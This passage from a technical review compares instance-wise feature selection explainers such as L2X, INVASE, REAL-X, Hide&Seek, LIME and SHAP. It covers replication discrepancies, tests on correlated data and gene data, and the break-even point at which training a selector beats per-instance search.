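| Oosterhuis | 5 | 10,000 | 79.2 / 34.7 | 45 / 64 |
| Ellinson | 3 | 10,000 | 27 / 65 | 27 / 64 |
| Ellinson | 4 | 10,000 | 36 / 65 | 36 / 64 |
| Ellinson | 5 | 10,000 | 44 / 65 | 45 / 64 |
| Ellinson | 5 | 1,000,000 | 83 / 32 | 45 / 64 |

With 10,000 instances, Ellinson and colleagues' L2X did no better than chance at any of the three sizes, so it had learned almost nothing about which features matter. The choice of k can't be the cause, because Oosterhuis and colleagues got far better results with the same k and the same amount of data.

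Differences in the networks and the training are more likely causes. Jethani and colleagues gave the selector three hidden layers and the predictor two, all 200 units wide, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Ellinson and colleagues used two hidden layers in each network, and the selector's were only 100 units wide. Their complete L2X run took three seconds on hardware where 500 epochs of REAL-X took over a minute, so L2X probably trained only briefly. With a million instances, L2X would get a hundred times as many updates per epoch at the same batch size, and its results with that many instances match those of the other two papers. Too little training fits these figures better than any other explanation, though they don't prove it.

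The papers also tuned the methods differently. Jethani and colleagues tried seven values of k or λ for each method and kept the one with the most accurate predictions. For Syn4, this gave k = 4 for L2X and a λ of 0.2 for INVASE and 0.05 for REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for INVASE, as in its original paper, and 0.15 for REAL-X. The lower penalty probably explains why INVASE found more relevant features in their test but made more false discoveries. Results also differed when λ was the same. Oosterhuis and colleagues ran REAL-X on Syn4 with the same λ of 0.05 as Jethani and colleagues, and got a false discovery rate of 41.9 percent instead of 10.7.

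The formulas are a less likely cause than they appear. Ellinson and colleagues checked the code released with the INVASE paper and found that it generates Syn3 with the same formula as the newer tests, not the one printed in the paper. The original INVASE results may therefore be comparable with later ones.

These disagreements matter because each new method's reputation depends on how well its developers trained the older ones. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) ranks its own method first on Syn4 to Syn6 and L2X above INVASE on all three sets, whereas Ellinson and colleagues' table puts INVASE above L2X. On Syn4, BIF's paper gives L2X 66.0 and INVASE 57.3. Instead of rerunning the older methods, Peng and colleagues copied the results from the INVASE paper, including a true positive rate of 79.5 percent for L2X on Syn4. If they had used a rerun as poor as the one described earlier,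 their own method's lead over L2X on that set would have grown from 16 points to about 50.

A lead of a few points in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, especially when that method's developers ran the test. A result that recurs across laboratories deserves more trust. REAL-X found a larger share of the relevant features than INVASE on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 in all three papers that tested both, although the margin ranged from 1 to 24 points. Hide&Seek has the best results in the first table, but they still need independent replication.

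### Correlated features

Real features are seldom independent. Ellinson and colleagues first gave every pair of features in Syn1 to Syn6 the same correlation and raised it from 0 to 0.9. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the two rates into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the true positive rate and P is 1 minus the false discovery rate. Hide&Seek consistently had the highest average F1.

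A second test used 23 features from the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The features were real, but Ellinson and colleagues generated the labels with the rules of Syn1 to Syn6, so the relevant features were known. Bills and payments from consecutive months, which are highly correlated, replaced most of the first ten features in those rules, and age served as the switch. The table gives medians of 20 runs.

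| Rule for the labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Syn2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn3 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Syn4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

No method is best on every dataset. Hide&Seek finds more of the relevant features than the other methods on the three sets with a switch, but INVASE is perfect on Syn2, where Hide&Seek finds two thirds of them and REAL-X about half. On the sets with a switch, more than a quarter of the features each method selects are irrelevant.

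The Syn2 result may be less damaging to Hide&Seek than it looks. If the features follow the order in which Ellinson and colleagues list them, the four relevant ones are bills from four consecutive months. One month's bill is a good predictor of the next, so two or three of them could predict the label almost as well as all four. A method that leaves one out would then lose points for a selection that nearly meets the formal aim. Consistent with this, Hide&Seek's AUROC on Syn2 was 0.885, compared with 0.878 for REAL-X and 0.863 for INVASE, which had found all four bills.

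With the customers' actual defaults as labels, the AUROCs were 0.770 for Hide&Seek, 0.771 for INVASE and 0.756 for REAL-X. The difference between the first two is smaller than the standard error. Nobody knows which features are relevant to these labels, so this test can't rank the explanations.

A smaller test on California housing data used longitude as a switch with three settings instead of two. It divided the state into three regions, and a different pair of housing features determined the label in each. Hide&Seek had a true positive rate of 97 percent and a false discovery rate of 17 percent. INVASE had the same false discovery rate but a true positive rate of 84 percent. REAL-X had a true positive rate of 79 percent and a false discovery rate of 10 percent. Hide&Seek's F1 score was 88, and INVASE and REAL-X both scored 83.

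Gene data allows a rough check of the methods against medical research. Ellinson and colleagues used data from 572 breast tumors to train the methods to distinguish four subtypes by the activity of 100 genes, then averaged each gene's importance over 100 test patients. Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and SHAP all ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 as the two most important genes, and earlier research had linked both to breast cancer. LIME ranked them fifth and seventh, and L2X had neither in its top ten. The agreement with earlier research supports the overall rankings, but it doesn't show whether the methods chose the right genes for any particular patient.

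### A comparison from outside these groups

Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, compared INVASE with a much simpler score: the absolute change in a boosted-tree model's prediction when one feature is removed, as a share of the total over all features. The data described invented store customers, online shoppers and gas stations, with known links between the features. Massi predicted twelve features in turn and explained 100 instances, counting a feature as selected if its score was at least 20 percent above an equal share.

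Massi reports a separate F1 for each feature. INVASE detected 13 relevant features, meaning its F1 for them was above zero. The removal score detected 30, including all of those 13, but INVASE's F1 was higher on 12 of the 13. For spending on promotions, for example, INVASE selected total spending every time and never the other two linked features, while the removal score detected all three, each with an F1 of less than 0.5.

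Two aspects of the test favor the removal score. A feature with no link to the target gets an F1 of zero whether or not a method selects it, so selecting it by mistake doesn't lower the method's score. The features are also highly correlated, and Massi counts every linked feature as relevant, whereas INVASE's penalty encourages it to keep one feature from a correlated group, as the search for a smallest sufficient subset requires. The results therefore show more about what each method is designed to find than about which is better. INVASE did fail outright on customers' age, though, where it never selected the only linked feature, spending on breakfast.

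### When training a selector pays off

Ellinson and colleagues timed each method on the same machine. The times cover training on 10,000 instances and explaining another 10,000:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SHAP, for decision trees | 2 seconds |
| L2X | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 76 seconds |
| LIME | 10 minutes 54 seconds |
| INVASE | 78 minutes 52 seconds |

INVASE took 62 times as long as REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues attribute this to INVASE's score-function gradients, but INVASE also trained for 10,000 epochs and REAL-X for only 500. Per epoch, INVASE was about three times as slow, so most of the difference comes from the length of training. Hide&Seek's speed is also hard to compare directly, because its networks have about 3,000 weights, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE.

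Suppose that training a selector takes time T, one pass through it takes p, and one per-instance search takes s. For n explanations, the selector takes T + np in total and the search takes ns. The selector is therefore faster when

n > T / (s − p),

provided that p is smaller than s. Tuning multiplies T. If the user trains the selector with m different values of λ or k, and each run takes t, then T = mt.

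LIME, for example, took 654 seconds to explain 10,000 instances, or about 0.065 seconds each. REAL-X took 76 seconds, all of which can count as training because a single pass through its selector takes so little time that p can be set to zero. With one training run, REAL-X is faster than LIME after 76 / 0.0654, or about 1,160 explanations. Jethani and colleagues tried seven values of λ, and counting all seven runs would raise T to 532 seconds and the break-even point to about 8,100 explanations. A clinic that explains 5,000 patient records a month would reach that point in the second month.

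| Selector | Break-even with LIME, one training run | Break-even with LIME, seven runs |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 46 | 320 |
| Hide&Seek | 76 | 540 |
| REAL-X | 1,160 | 8,100 |
| INVASE | 72,000 | 506,000 |

These numbers are approximate, because LIME's time includes training the model it explained. They also depend heavily on the search. SHAP's fast version, which works only for tree models, takes at most 0.0002 seconds per instance, so REAL-X would need at least 380,000 explanations to match its total time, even without any tuning. With large networks, the selector saves time after far fewer explanations. On ImageNet, sufficient subset training added about 59 hours to ordinary training, while the search method SIS took 262 seconds per image, so the extra training saves time overall after about 810 images.

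LIME and SHAP avoid this tuning cost, because cutting their rankings at a different length takes no new run.

Tuning can also lead to the wrong setting. Ellinson and colleagues calculated that choosing INVASE's λ by the highest AUROC would have given 0.45 or 0.95, both of which select worse features than the 0.1 they used. With 89 irrelevant features added to the synthetic sets, they would reasonably have chosen 1.2 based on the predictions. That value gave INVASE an F1 of 0 on Syn1, whereas 0.6 gave 100. They could identify the better value only because they already knew which features were relevant. Comparing settings by their EVAL-X scores instead would require training one more network.

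Hide&Seek was less sensitive to λ, but the extra features lowered its F1 too. It scored 66, 77 and 70 on Syn4 to Syn6, compared with 68 on each for REAL-X. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90 percent of the features, raised these scores to 73, 79 and 75. Training ten models takes about ten times as long, but still under a minute at the speed measured with eleven features.

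### The methods side by side

The times in this table are for training on and explaining 10,000 synthetic instances, without tuning.

| Method | Size control | Guard against encoding | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | k, the same for every instance | none | 3 seconds | can encode a digit in one pixel; no better than chance on Syn4 in one test |
| INVASE | λ; size varies | none | 79 minutes | often hides the switch; tuning by its own predictions can pick a bad λ |
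| REAL-X | λ; size varies | trains the predictor on random masks | 76 seconds | encodes when it can't show enough features; predicts poorly from very sparse masks |
| Hide&Seek | λ; size varies | replaces hidden features with random values | 5 seconds | fractional masks can reveal "hidden" values; missed a third of the relevant features on correlated Syn2 data |
| SUWR | λ and a step limit | selector sees only features already shown | one selector pass per step | often runs to the step limit and shows irrelevant features |
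| LIME | user cuts the ranking | trains no predictor that could learn a code | 11 minutes; no retraining for a new k | no better than chance when two features matter only together |
| SHAP | user cuts the ranking | trains no predictor that could learn a code | 2 seconds for tree models; far more for others | can give the switch a score of zero |
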